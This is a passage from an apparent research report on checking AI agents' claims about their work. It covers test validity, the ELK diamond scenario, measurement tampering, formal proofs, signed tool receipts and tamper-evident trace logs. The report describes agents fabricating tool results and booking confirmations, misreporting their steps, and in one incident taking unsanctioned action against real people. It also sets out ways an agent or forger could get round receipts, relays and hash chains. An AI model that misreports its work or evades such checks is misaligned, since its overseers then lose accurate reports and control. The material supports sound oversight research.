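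Letting the speaker choose is best when two equally important scores must reach a certain average, as in this example. Random checks can do better in some cases where neither fact is persuasive by itself. Suppose a lawyer claims that two testimonies contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each testimony has ten equally likely versions, any rule without randomness is wrong in at least 9 cases out of 100. If the lawyer must first commit to what both witnesses said and the judge then tosses a coin to decide which testimony to investigate, the judge is wrong in only 5 cases out of 100, because half of the false claims fail the check. But if the lawyer claims that the testimonies match, even with a coin toss the judge can do no better than reject the claim every time, which is wrong in 10 cases out of 100.

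An overseer with time to test only one of three components could use the same method to find out whether at least two work. The agent names two that it says work, and the overseer tests one of those at random. The agent has to name them before it learns which one the overseer will test. If each component is as likely to work as not, the error rate is 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness. These rates assume that the overseer cannot punish a lie, so an overseer who can might do better.

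### How far the premises fit an AI agent

Economists developed these models for people and firms, and not all of the premises fit AI agents equally well. A saved test result is hard evidence as long as the agent cannot write to the record, but the agent's assurance is still cheap talk. Disclosure takes the agent almost no effort, since it can attach a log instantly, but the overseer has to spend time reading it. Agents in SWE-chat make so many tool calls that an overseer who looks at one result per prompt would see only a small selection of the results. Overseers who only skim summaries, like most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, are unlikely to assume the worst about whatever is missing.

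The format determines whether the overseer knows that evidence exists. If a harness records every command, the overseer can see that the agent ran a test that it left out of its report. But most SWE-chat sessions include no reasoning text, so when it is missing, the overseer learns very little about the agent.

The agent's aims are the least certain part. Unraveling requires a sender who wants approval and anticipates how the receiver will interpret silence. An agent that omits test results out of habit, or to keep its report short, may omit good ones too. An overseer who assumes the worst is still protected against bad work from such an agent, but will also reject some good work. The overseer also cannot count on the agent being averse to deception, since many agents misdirected in the *Trilemma* staffing scenario.

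Agents also influence which evidence exists. If the agent in the database repair never listed the tables, it had no list to withhold. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a sender who secretly chooses, at no cost, what to find out about a yes-or-no question. As long as the sender can prove some good news, the receiver learns everything the sender has discovered. The sender can still influence the receiver's decision by choosing what not to find out.

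In Escudé's model, the receiver does best when the sender can prove only a definite yes and must make any weaker claim without proof. The sender then has a reason to find out the whole truth, because the sender gains nothing from partial good news. For the database repair, this would mean accepting the agent's work only if the required tables existed, and giving no credit for a set-up routine that finished without errors.

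## Raw measurements, test results and machine-checked proofs

A raw measurement comes from a process that the agent does not write, so the agent cannot reword it. But even a genuine reading can be a poor guide to the state of the world that the overseer wants to know about. Such a reading has low validity, a term from measurement theory that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack tests for AI models, defines as "the extent to which a measurement procedure measures what it purports to measure".

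### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The diamond's owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow most of what the machinery does. A model predicts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and a search procedure picks the actions whose footage they would rate highest.

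The owner can check a simple plan directly, but she can judge a complicated one only by the footage. Some complicated plans might end with the diamond gone while the camera still shows one. Nothing steers the search away from such plans, because people rate what the camera shows. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) adds that careful training might not help. A million examples in which the diamond was safe and people approved would fit the goal of keeping the diamond safe and the goal of making people think it is safe equally well.

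Suppose the camera shows a diamond whenever the diamond is there, and also after one ordinary theft in 100. Footage of a diamond then has a likelihood ratio of 100. But a good enough search will select only plans that end with a diamond on camera, whether or not the diamond is there, so the ratio falls to 1 even though the camera works as well as before.

### Whether better sensors would help

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, but dangerous to depend on adding more and more of them to protect a diamond from the system that guards it. They also warn that sensors that work against today's systems might fail against a more sophisticated one.

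The first reason is strongest for someone who wants a method that works in the worst case, as ARC did. An overseer who has to accept or reject a repair today can use sensors that are reliable with the current agent, as long as she retests them when a stronger model replaces it.

Using several sensors can also expose tampering that only partly succeeds. In the post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, point out that if a system defeats only one of two cameras, the recordings will differ and the owner will know something is wrong. The owner learns less from matching recordings, because they would also match if the system had defeated both cameras.

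The overseer can also take readings that the agent cannot foresee. Arms inspectors have a similar problem when equipment has been out of their hands and may have been tampered with. Li and Vavrek (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, ran a radiation detector through a random sequence of settings and compared its output with that of a reference detector that had stayed in a secure laboratory. The comparison could detect representative tampering even though manufacturing and wear cause slight differences between untouched detectors. An overseer of software could choose random inputs after the agent has finished, then run both the new program and a trusted one on them. The overseer will usually have a trusted program for checking behaviour that the agent should have left alone, but seldom one for behaviour that the user asked it to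 add.

ARC itself proposed asking the model about the room. The predictor must somehow represent that the camera no longer shows the real room, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. Developers could therefore add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" would report what the predictor has worked out, in human terms. A "human simulator" would report what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only where the footage would fool people, and people cannot supply correct training answers in those cases. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator does better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

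Christiano and colleagues argue that a penalty on complexity may not favour the translator. The translator does not have to model a person, but translation could still be more complicated than modelling one if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, for instance atom by atom. They found a counterexample to each strategy they considered, though they were optimistic about significant progress by the end of 2022.

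### Looking for false readings inside the model

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood studied a narrower version of the problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good outcome. They built four datasets, including short programs that act on a diamond in a vault and stories about an AI system with a profit target. Each example had several measurements and a true outcome. In a trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always matched the outcome. In the rest, the measurements were sometimes all good when the outcome was bad. The task was to start with a model that could predict the measurements and use it to distinguish these false successes from real ones, without seeing the true outcomes in training.

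The method that worked best on most of the datasets looked for internal activity similar to that in examples where the readings disagreed. It generally beat simple baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on the true outcomes. On the fourth dataset, of functions and their test results, the simple baselines did better than the new methods. Roger and colleagues expect failed tampering attempts to leave strong evidence in realistic cases, but note that they do not in this dataset.

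A reviewer commenting on the post raised the more basic objection that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. The post says such measurements do exist for running a power plant. They surely exist for repairing a database too, but probably not for a research strategy that takes five years to produce results. The reviewer also regretted that other researchers had hardly used the benchmark.

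The Redwood researchers drew on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) wider idea of looking for unusual activity inside a model. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the aim is again to distinguish a diamond that remains in the vault from one that only appears to. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested the idea on two small models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They had trained the models to answer correctly when a question came with certain names and to use a faulty rule when it came with others. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to flag use of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

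Their scores give the chance that a detector ranks a faulty case as more suspicious than a normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. One scoring method averaged 0.94 on the Mistral model but only 0.79 on the Llama model, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection also became harder, often much harder, when the researchers varied the names, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly learned to recognise a name. Johnston and colleagues think such methods might be useful when little is at stake.

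*MechELK* (2026) reports a more recent method that identified hidden knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. To turn that into a likelihood ratio, an overseer would also need the method's false positive rate. For now, internal detectors can give an overseer a reason to check further, but they are too unreliable to replace a second measurement of the outcome.

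### What a passing test establishes

NIST, the US standards agency, describes cheating on an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. Software tests have this gap even when nobody exploits it. Passing a test shows only that one version of a program, in one environment, gave the expected results on the chosen inputs.

Roger and colleagues illustrate how little passing tests can mean with a function that should add two numbers. The tests check that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A function that just doubles its first input passes both, but would return 2 for 1 + 2.

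A passing test result counts as a raw measurement if the overseer chose the test and ran it where the agent could not interfere. It is weaker evidence if the agent wrote the test or picked the result from many runs. Even when the test is independent, a program usually has to interpret a log to extract the result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of ways to judge repairs, describes an audit that found errors in this step, so a recorded pass may not match what happened in the test run.

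Much of the evidence on wrong repairs, or patches, that pass their tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the developers' patch and tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in such tests. Some never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

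*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Changing a function that makes text safe to display also required changing one that turns web addresses into links. The developers' test checked only the first function, so a patch that didn't fix the second passed every test.

Estimates of how often wrong patches pass tests depend on how thoroughly auditors check. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an older manual analysis, which found that 12.75 per cent of 251 patches from one agent passed but were wrong. A later audit ran all the developers' available tests on 877 passing patches from three systems, and 68 patches, or 8 per cent, failed. The auditors then generated tests to find differences between each patch and the developers' repair. These flagged 260 patches, 215 of which had passed the developers' tests.

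A patch that differs from the developers' repair is not necessarily wrong, because the repair may include behaviour that nobody asked for. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

The highest recent figure comes from Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, who had the model Claude Opus 4.8 attempt all 500 issues. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 425. AI auditors then tried to write a test that each passing patch would fail and the developers' repair would pass. They succeeded for 134 patches, nearly a third of those that had passed. If their verdicts are right, and if every patch that failed the hidden tests was wrong, the results look like this:

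| | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 291 | 0 |
| Wrong patches | 134 | 75 |

Of the 209 wrong patches, 134 (64 per cent) passed, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. An overseer who was 58 per cent confident in a patch would be 68 per cent confident after it passed. If only half of those 134 patches were really wrong, the ratio would still be only 2.1. This can be explained without any faking, because the agent could run the project's existing tests before submitting and had probably already removed many of the mistakes that such tests detect. A failure is much more informative, since hardly any correct patches should fail.

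### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof can cover all of them. The user first writes a formal statement, for example that a program returns the right answer for every permitted input. A proof assistant such as Lean then checks each step of the proof mechanically. The overseer can rerun the checker, so it does not matter who wrote the proof.

A proof accepted by a proof checker is about as close to hard evidence as an agent can offer. The agent can withhold a proof, but it can't get one accepted for a false statement unless the checker has a bug, the proof uses a false assumption as an axiom, or a placeholder stands in for a missing step. Software can search for placeholders and list the axioms. An overseer who runs these checks can treat the formal statement as practically settled.

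But people usually read a description of the statement in ordinary words, and Lean can't check that the description matches the statement. Any misrepresentation therefore has to come from the description, which makes it a case of framing. The theorem is true, but the reader may have a different one in mind.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One formal version leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. Another reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". The correct version requires a single point where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point. The reversed version requires only that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high, which is always true because each point can serve as its own answer. Lean accepts all these versions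 as well-formed statements.

Requiring a proof catches the first of these errors but not the second. The version without the condition is false, because an empty set has no point at which to attain a maximum, so no agent could prove it. The reversed version is true and takes one line to prove. An overseer who has an accepted proof should therefore worry most about errors that make a statement easier to prove.

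### How often statements and descriptions diverge

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 198 of them. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these as not matching the original, and a majority of the human reviewers agreed in 54 of those cases. At least 27 per cent of the well-formed translations were therefore wrong.

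One of these was the statement that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. By convention, Lean's standard mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition, but it does not contain the identity. A reader who knew the mathematics but not the convention could easily miss this. One of the three reviewers gave the translation full marks.

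Feedback from Lean caused many of the errors. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages and try again raised the share of well-formed statements by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected. An agent that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it may change its meaning.

Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which produced well-formed statements 94 and 96 per cent of the time without tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of their translations. Two AI models reviewed these more closely and found that only 4 were translation errors and most of the rest were the judge's mistakes. That count somewhat understates the error rate, because nobody reviewed the translations the judge had accepted and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The textbooks are also public,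 so both models may have seen them in training. Still, mistranslations of textbook theorems now seem uncommon for the best models.

An overseer is worried about false claims, but textbook theorems are nearly all true. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean and checks them. Experts found that the translation failed to match 18 of 1,038 correct steps (under 2 per cent) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19 per cent). A common cause was that the system silently corrected the student's mistake, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. For example, if a student left out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices did not fit, Lean rejected the step as written and the system repaired it.

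A translator's average error rate can thus look reassuring even though most of the danger comes from mistranslated false claims. If every mismatched translation of an incorrect step made the step look correct, about one in five incorrect steps would pass. Acceptance would then have a likelihood ratio of at most about 5 in favor of the step being correct, however reliable Lean is.

Claims about software are harder to translate than theorems because users rarely state everything that matters in their requests. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a plot's axis cut off part of a histogram. Their formal specification requires the tightest box around all the points. A box that was only required to contain the points could be absurdly large.

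When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write such specifications, only 56 per cent passed an audit, averaged over three verification languages. The rest usually failed because they covered only some of the functions involved in the issue, so code could satisfy the specification and still fail in the others. The agent resolved 85 per cent of issues without a specification. Requiring it to write one and prove its code against it did not increase that share, but giving it a correct specification raised the share to about 95 per cent.

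About half of the agent's own specifications failed the audit even when the patch passed the hidden tests, so an accepted proof often concerned the wrong requirement. The audit results were still informative about whether a patch would pass those tests, although the auditors never saw the patch. Specifications passed the audit in 49.5 per cent of the cases where the patch passed and in 7.7 per cent of the cases where it failed, a ratio of about 6.4. The auditors were AI models, and Ma and colleagues treat their verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

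An overseer can also have a second model formalise the same request independently and ask for a proof that the two versions are equivalent. If the checker accepts the proof, the versions agree, though both may contain the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues obtained such proofs for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations. The remaining pairs may also be equivalent, since the search for a proof was limited.

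Nobody can prove that a formal statement matches an informal intention, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so someone still has to read the statement and compare it with the request. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. Software has a further gap, because their proofs concern a version of the patch rewritten in a verification language, while the server runs the Python original.

### A query for the missing tables

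To catch specifications that are too weak, Ma and colleagues require each one to reject the code as it was before the repair. An overseer can check any measurement the same way, by confirming that it gives a failing result while the fault is still present.

The user with the missing tables could have written a query that selects the columns the indexers read from each table but returns no rows. A database returns an error for such a query if a table or column does not exist, so empty tables with the right names but the wrong columns would not pass. The query would have failed before the repair, showing that it can detect the fault. After the repair, the user would have run it again on the server's own database, once the set-up routine had finished but before the indexers started.

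A result with no missing-table errors would have confirmed the agent's claim that the tables existed before the indexers needed them, but not that the indexers worked. In the session Yang and colleagues describe, the routine had discarded every command, so the query would have returned the same missing-table errors as before the edit.

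## Tool outputs and signed receipts

The user with the missing tables could also have asked the agent to run the query and report the result. The database's reply would be tool output, but the agent's description of that reply would be part of its work report. A model can write that a query returned no errors even if it did return errors, or if the model never ran it.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a booking site, skipped the snapshot that would have shown it the result, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. Anyone who opened the calendar later would have found what looked like a separate record of the booking. Only the saved tool calls showed that the agent had never seen a confirmation.

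### Results from tools that never ran

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted how often 13 models fabricated results from simulated tools such as a weather service and a calendar. A response counted as fabricated if it asserted a result that had to come from a tool when no tool had returned anything. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5 per cent for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5 per cent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged.

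The harness caused much of the fabrication. It required each model to write an action, such as a weather query, and later a line beginning "Final Answer". If a model wrote both in one response, the harness accepted the answer and ended the session without running the action. Of the commercial models' 469 responses in which no tool ran, 462 contained both an action and a final answer. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 per cent of sessions with this harness, but in 93.5 per cent when it could send its calls through a dedicated interface. Gurram suggests that a harness should stop the model after each action, or reject a final answer that follows an action the harness has not run.

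A fabrication rate therefore describes a model and its harness together. Most of these models are far behind today's best, so the exact rates matter less than how the fabrication arose. Fabrication did not depend on the tools being simulated. In a smaller test on other tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated results in 13.8 per cent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 per cent with real ones.

Readers who see only an agent's answer can easily miss that it ran no tool. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran none in 94 per cent of the ordinary tasks that Gurram could verify. A crude scoring method that looked for expected words passed 63.4 per cent of its responses, while a check against the recorded calls and their correct results passed 5.6 per cent. People who had only a task description to compare answers with made the same mistake. Their majority verdict differed from the check in 18 cases, and in eight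 of these the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool.

### Values asserted after a tool has failed

An agent may also call the right tool and get nothing usable back. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance. They forced the model to call the tool, which returned the same faulty response however often the model retried.

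A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it declined and gave a false reason, such as having no access to account balances. The label does not imply intent. It covers a model that invents a balance of $4,182.30 and one that passes on the garbled text "#Zx!!" as the balance. The table gives the share of dishonest responses for each type of failure, with each figure based on 86 responses. One prompt gave no instruction about tool output, and the other told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

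| What the tool returned | Status it reported | No instruction | Told to use the tool's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 1.2% | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 1.2% | 0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Garbled text | OK | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | OK | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | OK | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 5.8% | 8.1% |
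| A response cut off before the value | OK | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| All eight types | | 10.2% | 14.1% |

When the tool reported a failure, the model almost always admitted it. The model did worse when it had to infer the failure from a response marked "OK", especially if the response had something else in place of the real value. Prompts that ship with agent frameworks did not prevent this. The model was dishonest in about 12 per cent of cases with the prompt from smolagents, 13 per cent with LlamaIndex's and 25 per cent with CrewAI's, though the last two figures came from a slightly different procedure. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

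Dishonest responses fell from 97 out of 688 to 6 when the prompt required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. More than 99 per cent of the responses marked FAILED were honest, whereas nearly half of those that omitted the line contained a fabrication, so an overseer should treat a missing line as a warning. But because the model writes the line itself, this seems to help only when a model would otherwise gloss over a failure, and it would not prevent deliberate deception. Sethi and colleagues also suggest having software turn empty or garbled results into explicit errors before they reach the model, which would not depend on the model's cooperation.

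### How a receipt works

A receipt is a signed record that a particular tool call took place and what it returned. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the harness writes the receipts and a checker compares the model's claims with them:

1. The model requests a tool call, such as a search for emails from Alice. The harness runs the search.
2. The harness computes a hash of the search's inputs and another of its raw output. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different hash.
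3. The harness signs the tool's name, both hashes, the time and an identifier, using a secret key that the model never sees. It stores the receipt in a ledger, along with facts it has extracted from the output, such as the number of results and the senders' names.
4. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and tags each factual claim with the receipt behind it and the kind of claim it is, such as a direct report or an inference.
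5. The checker looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

Suppose the search finds three emails from Alice, so the receipt records a count of 3, but the model tells the user that she sent five. The checker finds the receipt the model cited, confirms that the signature is valid, compares the two numbers, and flags the claim as a misstatement. It would also catch a claim that Alice had sent nothing, because the receipt shows three results, or a claim about a search that never ran, because the ledger would have no receipt for it. If the model wrote that Alice seemed worried, the checker could confirm only that her emails existed, and would label the worry an inference.

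Basu writes that the signature covers the number of results, but the printed formula leaves that number out. In a system that followed the formula, someone who could edit the ledger could change the 3 to a 5 without invalidating the signature. If the harness had kept the raw output, the overseer could still catch the change by checking the output's hash and recounting the emails.

### Detection rates and costs

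Basu tested the system on 1,800 responses in four languages, of which 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error. It detected these shares of each type:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A claim that nothing was found, when something was | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
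| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

It also flagged 4 per cent of the clean responses. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 per cent, but the six types were equally common and their detection rates average only 87 per cent. At the lower rate, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 (0.96/0.13), which would raise the probability that a response is clean from 50 per cent to about 88 per cent.

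The check added about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing its answers took three to five seconds and detected 45 per cent of the errors. Basu also compares receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a particular output. These take minutes per query and would not expose the claim about five emails, because the model did produce it.

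The checker can easily compare five with three, but it first has to extract the "five" from ordinary prose. This sometimes caused errors in Chinese, for example, which groups large numbers in units of ten thousand. The system also relies on models to tag their claims, which they did between 85 and 92 per cent of the time. It treats an untagged response as having no evidence behind it.

Inserted errors may also be easier to find than those that agents make on their own. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, tested a similar system that identifies claims of completed actions without relying on tags. The system judged 93.2 per cent of 250 benchmark responses correctly. On 60 responses from agents using live tools, it caught 25 of the 26 that made unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 that did not. Seven of these false alarms were honest reports of failed attempts.

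On those figures, passing the check multiplies the odds that a response is honest by about 16, but an alarm multiplies the odds that it makes an unsupported claim by only about 2.5. The sample is small, but an overseer could reasonably use such alarms to decide what to look at again. Training an agent to avoid alarms would be riskier, since it might learn to stop mentioning failed attempts.

### Who signs the receipt

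In Basu's system, the agent's own platform holds the signing key. The model cannot forge a receipt unless it gets the key, but the company that runs the platform can. The same key verifies the signatures, so an outside overseer who could check receipts could also forge them. The system is acceptable for a company that wants to know whether its own agents report accurately. It gives little protection to a customer who buys an agent's work from another company, because the seller can forge the receipts.

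Maxwell puts the signing key in a separate program that relays calls between the agent and its tools, and uses signatures that anyone can check with a public key. An agent that takes over its own process still cannot sign anything unless it can also reach that key. But the operator controls the relay, and the relay records only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with direct access to a command line could act without leaving a receipt.

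*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign the record of it, because an operator who controls both the agent and its records can rewrite them. An airline, for example, would sign a receipt showing the booking request it received and the reply it sent. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, then add it to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The owner would search the log for receipts linked to the agent's access token and compare them with the agent's account.

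The owner then has to trust the airline to record the exchange truthfully, but no longer has to trust the agent or its operator. She also has to trust a registry to list which key belongs to which service, and the log to return every matching receipt. If the log returned only ten of twenty receipts, those ten would still pass every check. A service that colluded with the operator could sign a false receipt, although other services involved in the same job might have no matching record.

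Signing takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds per call, not counting publication. The greater obstacle is that every service has to take part, and Figuera reports that none does as of 2026. The method in *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) requires no changes to the service. It adds a notary, a third party that helps run the encrypted connection between the agent's host and the service. The notary cannot read the messages, but it signs a commitment to them that the host can later use to prove what the service sent.

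| Who signs | Whom the overseer must trust | What the service must do | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's platform (Basu) | The platform's operator | Nothing | About 12 ms per response, including the check of claims |
| A separate relay (Maxwell) | The operator, and that no calls bypass the relay | Nothing | About 9 to 18 ms per response, including the check of claims |
| The receiving service (Figuera) | The service, the key registry and the log | Sign and publish receipts | About 0.45 ms per call, plus publication |
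| A notary (Grigor and colleagues) | The notary and the service | Nothing | Calls take 15 to 80 per cent longer at first, and two to seven times as long by the 32nd message |

Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that two of four major providers, Anthropic and Google, already sign parts of a model's reasoning or its tool requests in their commercial products. These signatures let the provider confirm that its own model wrote the text, but outsiders cannot verify them. They also cover only what the model wrote, so an overseer who doubts a reported result still needs a record of what the tool returned.

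An overseer who owns the service may not need any of these systems. The user with the missing tables ran the database and could have set it to log every query it received. That log would be a record from the receiving side, as long as the agent had no permission to change it.

### What a valid receipt leaves open

A valid receipt is hard evidence only that a particular call returned a particular output, provided the signer is honest and has kept the key safe. The output may still be wrong. Of the claims that Basu's system labelled "Fully Verified", 98.7 per cent were correct, and most of the rest repeated an error in the tool's output. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, six of the eight failures came with the status "OK", so a receipt could record each as a successful call.

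The tool may also be hostile. Maxwell points out that a malicious server can report success for something it never did, and the relay will sign a receipt for that report. A receipt signed by the server would be no better. Even a correct output doesn't show that the tool did only what it should. In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built counterfeit tools that returned the right output but also had a hidden effect that the task forbade. Agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of 60 trials when it came first in the list of tools, and never when it came lower down. An overseer can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which tools the agent may use.

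The agent usually chooses the call, and a genuine answer to the wrong question can look convincing. Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first call, for example replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. Where the altered call ran without an error, wrong answers rose from 26 to 71 per cent, and agents seldom noticed the change and repeated the call correctly. An agent seeking approval could do the same deliberately by listing the tables in a test database it knew was complete. The receipt would be valid, but its input hash would not match the query the user had in mind, and the user would have to compare the inputs as well as the result to notice.

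The agent could also cite only the receipts for its passing test runs, so the overseer has to check the ledger for receipts the agent left out.

Finally, the output may not support the agent's conclusion. Even a perfect receipt showing that the set-up routine finished without errors would be little evidence that the tables existed. Basu's checker tests whether the evidence the agent cites exists, not whether the agent's reasoning from it is sound. The user would learn more by writing the query for the missing tables herself, specifying which database it must run on, and accepting only a receipt for that call.

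## Execution traces of what the agent did

A signed receipt shows that one call took place and what it returned. An overseer who wants to see what the agent did before and after that call needs the execution trace, which records the whole session in order.

Agents often write a procedural trace, which is the model's own step-by-step account of its work, such as "checked the tables, then updated the set-up". It may have numbered steps and exact commands, so in a log file it can look just like an execution trace. But software writes each entry in an execution trace when the agent acts, whereas the model writes the procedural trace itself and can include steps it never took. A procedural trace is therefore no harder to falsify than a work report.

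Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that investigates database failures and keeps a procedural trace of what it intended, observed and concluded at each step. They give the example of an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

### What a trace settles in the database case

A complete trace of the database repair would show which files the agent edited, whether it opened the set-up routine before adding calls to it, and whether it ran any command between the edit and its assurance to the user. The order matters as much as the commands. If the agent listed the tables before editing the code, the listing is evidence only about the old code. For the same reason, a reader should check whether the agent edited anything after the last passing test.

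The trace would show whether the repair worked only if the agent had looked at the tables. It also would not show why the agent acted. Vispute and Kadam compare two runs in which their agent checks the listener, the part of a database system that accepts incoming connections. The commands and results are identical, but in one run the agent checks the listener because it is working through every layer of the system in turn, and in the other because it has recognised a code in the error message.

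A trace also leaves out events that its recorder has no access to. If the agent runs a script, a log of its commands may include the script's name but not what the script does. If a colleague creates the missing tables by hand from another computer, the agent's trace will show a working server after the edit, and a reader could easily conclude that the edit fixed the server.

### Recording from outside the agent

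Vispute and Kadam propose three recorders that the agent cannot switch off:

- A wrapper around each tool logs every request and reply.
- A hook in the command line logs each command just before it runs.
- A background program logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but cannot write to them. After the session, a separate program compares them with the agent's procedural trace. It checks for steps the agent reported but never took, actions it took but didn't report, and details that differ, such as Montreal in one record and Ashburn in the other. It then gives the procedural trace a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

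Suppose the agent in the database case had reported that it edited the code, ran the set-up routine and listed the tables. If the recorders had logged only the first two actions, comparing the report with the logs would show that the agent had made up the third.

Vispute and Kadam have tried parts of their system on a working agent but do not yet report how many discrepancies it catches. A single score could also hide the discrepancy that matters. An agent that reported 199 of 200 actions correctly would presumably score close to 1, even if it also reported a table listing that never happened. An overseer should therefore read the list of mismatches as well as the score.

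The three recorders can also miss network activity. If a script sends data to another computer, the command log would show only a single command, and the file log might show nothing. A record of network traffic can capture the transfer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability during which its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The team investigated and found that some of the agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

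### A worked hash chain

Even if the agent can't reach the recorder, anyone who later breaks into the machine that stores the log could change it, and so could the company that owns the machine. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that reveals such changes. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so every hash depends on the whole history up to that point.

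A toy version computes each entry's hash by multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the number of letters in the entry, and keeping the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0. Suppose the agent listed the tables and found none, and someone later changes "none" to "all".

| Entry | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added calls to routine | 3 × 0 + 19 | 19 | 19 |
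| Ran set-up routine | 3 × 19 + 15 | 72 | 72 |
| Listed tables: none found | 3 × 72 + 21 = 237 | 37 | 36 |
| Sent report | 3 × 37 + 10 = 121 | 21 | 18 |

If the forger changes only the third entry, its hash no longer matches, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. A more careful forger would also replace the last two hashes with 36 and 18. The altered log would then be consistent, and only someone who had kept the original final hash of 21 could tell that it had changed. That person would also notice if the forger had deleted the last entry.

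The toy hash is easy to defeat because any replacement with the same number of letters has the same hash. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

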